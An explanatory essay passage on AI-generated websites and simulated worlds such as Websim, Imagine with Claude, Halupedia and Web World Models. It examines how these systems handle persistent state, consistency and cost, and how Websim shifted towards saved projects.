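### Environments and software on demand

Bach gave a broader account, telling Latent Space that Websim shifts attention from agents that people talk to towards environments that they interact with. In his view, the chatbot format had made ChatGPT far more useful than GPT-3 in everyday work, but it also made it hard to get the system to be anything except a chatbot. He thought Websim restored some of the freedom to use a language model in other ways.

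Haisfield compared the language model to a computer's processor. A processor carries out simple commands, which programmers combine to build whatever they want, while a model takes complex commands in ordinary language. He thought the tools of 2024 were approaching the "Commodore 64 of generative AI," a reference to the 1980s home computer on which many people learned to program.

The comparison leaves out memory. A processor's stored values stay the same until an instruction changes them. When somebody buys the last lamp in an ordinary online shop, the database reduces the stock to zero, and the next customer can't buy one. In a generated shop, the model can write "sold out" on the next page, but a customer with a different browsing history may still find plenty of lamps.

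A generated internet lacks persistent state, information that stays the same between visits. Bach recognized this, saying that after a dramatic change of state, such a system will "pretend that there was this transition" and generate something new. He described Websim and WorldSim as still in their infancy, and his phrase "stub functionality" fairly describes many early pages.

Software companies employ teams to design one product for everybody. In *Personal Computation*, Jem Gold saw Websim as the reverse, a world where "user intention creates software at runtime," meaning while the program is running. Someone could say "give me my calendar" and get an interface made for them, with their own data in it.

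The data is the difficult part of this example. *The Web of Babel* offers a generated Google calendar with a reminder to call Mom. It looks right, but the appointments are made up. A useful calendar has to read real appointments and save new ones, so the model can't invent the whole system. Gold's proposal allows for this by feeding the user's data into the generated interface, but the original Websim had no store of user data.

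Gold also quotes the writer Robin Sloan, who made a messaging app for his family and compared it to a home-cooked meal. Sloan liked that "it won't change unless we want it to change." The quotation supports Gold's case for software made for a few people, but it counts against software that exists only for a moment. Kinlan's time-zone page is a better example of momentary software. He had a meeting to arrange between New York and Mountain View and might never need the page again, but the hours on it had to be correct.

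### Where can the facts live?

Several later systems tried to make generated worlds more stable. They differ mainly in where they keep the facts that should stay the same.

For five days in 2025, subscribers to Anthropic's Claude Max plan could use Imagine with Claude, a desktop in the browser whose programs Claude wrote on request. In *AI desktop in Anthropic's browser*, Wintermeyer describes opening a terminal and changing files that didn't exist. The changes appeared at once in the file manager, because Claude was simulating both windows from the same context. When he requested a database of ten years of lottery numbers, Claude searched the internet for them and built a program to display them. It worked out what each click should do as he made it.

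This was more coherent than a series of unrelated pages, but the context was limited to 100,000 tokens, and the user had to restart once it was full. After one request to remove some yellow notes, the counter was at 15,000. Claude also had trouble identifying what was on the screen. It removed the notes by guessing what their code might be called, and on a fresh desktop it sometimes failed at the same task. Wintermeyer got a digital clock from one prompt, but an analog clock needed three more before it worked, and complex interactions caused noticeable delays. Better models should reduce the bugs, but a desktop that keeps its files only in the context will still lose them on a restart.

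When the model behind Halupedia, the encyclopedia of invented entries, writes an article, it attaches hidden notes to links whose articles don't exist yet. These notes contain dates and other facts that the future articles should be consistent with. The instructions allow the encyclopedia to be absurd, but "it must not contradict itself."

The site contradicted itself anyway. In *A Deranged New Wikipedia Clone Is Made Entirely of Surreal AI Hallucinations*, Landymore followed a link from an article on the Great Pigeon Census of 1887 to one on the society behind it. The first article gave 1891 as the year the society dissolved, and the second gave 1927. Perhaps the hidden note omitted the date, or perhaps the model didn't use it. An instruction to be consistent doesn't guarantee a single date the way a database that stores only one does. One example can't show how common contradictions are,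 but this one was a single click from one of the site's top articles.

Halupedia does solve the problem of reloading. Gizmodo's *A Wikipedia Clone Built on AI Hallucinations Is Here to Hasten Along* reports that anyone who searches for an existing topic gets the existing article. Saving pages created a different problem, because users choose the topics and everyone can see them. Racist titles soon appeared in the list of trending articles, and a deleted page's title could still appear there. Landymore found that the model mostly ignored the racist meaning and wrote harmless nonsense, but the titles stayed as users had written them.

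### Rules in code

*Web World Models* divides a world into physics, which ordinary code controls, and imagination, which the model supplies. Physics here includes any firm rules and the most important facts, such as how much money a player has or whether a door is locked.

The code always calculates the new physics first, as P′ = f(P, a), where P is the current physics, a is the user's action, and f is a fixed set of rules. The model then writes a description, sampled from its probabilities given P′. The description isn't an input to f, so it can't change the rules. If the model writes that a guard hands over a key, the player still has no key unless the code adds one.

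AI Spire, one of the paper's demonstrations, is a card game that shows how the model and the program work together. After winning a fight, a player can wish for a new card, such as a fireball that both burns and freezes an enemy. The model fills in a form with the card's name, its description and codes for its effects. The program checks the form and carries out the effects. The model can combine effects in new ways, but it can't add an effect that the program has no rule for.

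To keep places the same without storing them all, the system in the paper applies a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same number, to a planet's coordinates. The resulting number fixes the model's random choices, so in principle a traveler who returns finds the same planet. This should work only while the model and its instructions stay the same. It also restores the planet as first generated, so the code has to save any later changes separately, such as a mine the traveler dug. The paper's galaxy demonstration also saves generated text in files, so the claim of permanence "with no storage cost" is too strong.

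The phrase "hallucination-free worlds" in the conclusion is also too strong. Code can stop a player from spending money twice, but it can't check every sentence of a travel guide. The paper says its atlas "correctly" gave Nairobi a "desert-bloom" theme, but Nairobi is a fairly green highland city. The paper offers demonstrations but no failure rates or user studies. Even so, the division is a convincing answer to the vanishing stock of lamps, because a program can keep count of them.

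Other researchers have made similar divisions. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) places Web World Models among approaches that use code to make worlds "interpretable, composable, and verifiable." In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent writes the changes to a world and a video model draws the result. Code determines what happens and "which consequences persist." It also keeps the world running between the agent's decisions, so the agent's slow model doesn't have to calculate every small movement.

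These systems resemble Websim, but resemblance isn't evidence of influence. *Web World Models* doesn't cite it, and *The Web of Babel* doesn't mention it.

### The price of a click

Once an ordinary website has been designed, sending the same page to millions of people costs very little, but on a generated website every new click adds the cost of writing a page. *The Web of Babel* describes its browser as "not fast or cheap." Each page costs between 1 and 25 cents, depending on the model and the length. The user supplies a key to a model provider's service and pays the bill.

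The wait comes partly from how web pages work. The browser shows the page as the model writes it, but modern pages usually begin with a lot of styling and script code, so the reader sees nothing until the model finishes writing it.

*LLM Navigator* (2026) describes a browser similar to Websim, built the same month at a Mistral hackathon in Tokyo. When someone clicks a link, the model sees both the previous page and the new address, much as in Websim. After an image generator quickly used up all the credits, the developer switched mainly to vector graphics, which a model can write as code. This technique, used here to save money and time, also produced the square cat that Bach admired.

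*Web World Models* suggests keeping the program working with duller content when the model is slow or unavailable. Instead of new text from the model, the system shows saved text or, as a last resort, fills in a template that a person wrote in advance.

Saving generated pages cuts the cost and the wait, but it also stops the pages from changing. A site that saves most of its pages starts to resemble an ordinary website written by a language model. Generating new pages is then worth the cost mainly when a visitor wants something nobody has asked for before.

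### From invented addresses to lasting projects

Websim moved towards saved work quite early. By mid-2024, its home page was full of other users' apps, with a prompt box at the top, according to Tom's Guide's *Meet Websim*. The reviewer typed a five-word request for Missile Command, the 1980 arcade game, and got a playable version in seconds. Over several more prompts, he added a restart button, a high score and a 3D landscape. After two hours at most, he had a game that was fun but "still a bit janky." He used the address bar to request a program, then kept improving that program instead of clicking through to new pages.

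Later features supported this way of working. What appears to be an early version of Websim's *The Guide* calls multifile projects the "newest major feature." These let the model split a large program into several files and change only the relevant one. Users could also edit the code directly and upload images, sounds and 3D models.

A fuller version of Websim's *The Guide*, circulating by August 2025, reads like the manual for a game-making platform. Projects have a version history, so a user can return to an earlier version when a change breaks something. A project's owner can adopt another user's remix into the original, and the history credits the person who made it. Multiplayer features let people use a page together, and a database saves forum posts or gallery entries between visits. The owner can inspect the entries, delete them and ban whoever posted them.

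The database is a conventional way to supply what Bach's generated software lacked. The model writes the program, and the database stores the facts. *Web World Models* divides the work similarly, although neither source reports a connection.

The guide also describes the remaining faults. A button tries to repair errors automatically, but it sometimes produces the same error again, and the guide then recommends returning to a working version and trying a different prompt or model. It says "running Websim and especially the AI models is expensive." The earlier version gave everyone at least 25 credits a day. In the later one, some models are free and unlimited, while others cost credits that users can earn through quests, daily streaks and popular projects. These rewards look like the gamification Haisfield used to work on, though the guide doesn't say who designed them.

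In a comment from March 2025, ClassicRob, who is probably Haisfield, was more candid about what people made. He had helped someone build a Websim game called Doge Decimator. They had ChatGPT turn real government data into a structured file, then built the game around it. When something broke, they often went back to a version that worked and wrote a different prompt. He thought the hardest part was deciding what the player would do over and over, and he said that most people "vibe code toys and playgrounds, not games," where vibe coding means making software by describing it to a model.

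That claim is more modest than the one about matching any intention. The model could write the code for a game, but a person still had to work out why anyone would keep playing.

In April 2026, South Park Commons still listed Websim among its companies, describing it as "the web browser for your imagination." The listing doesn't show whether the product was still being developed or how many people used it, and no reliable public source establishes its status in late 2026.
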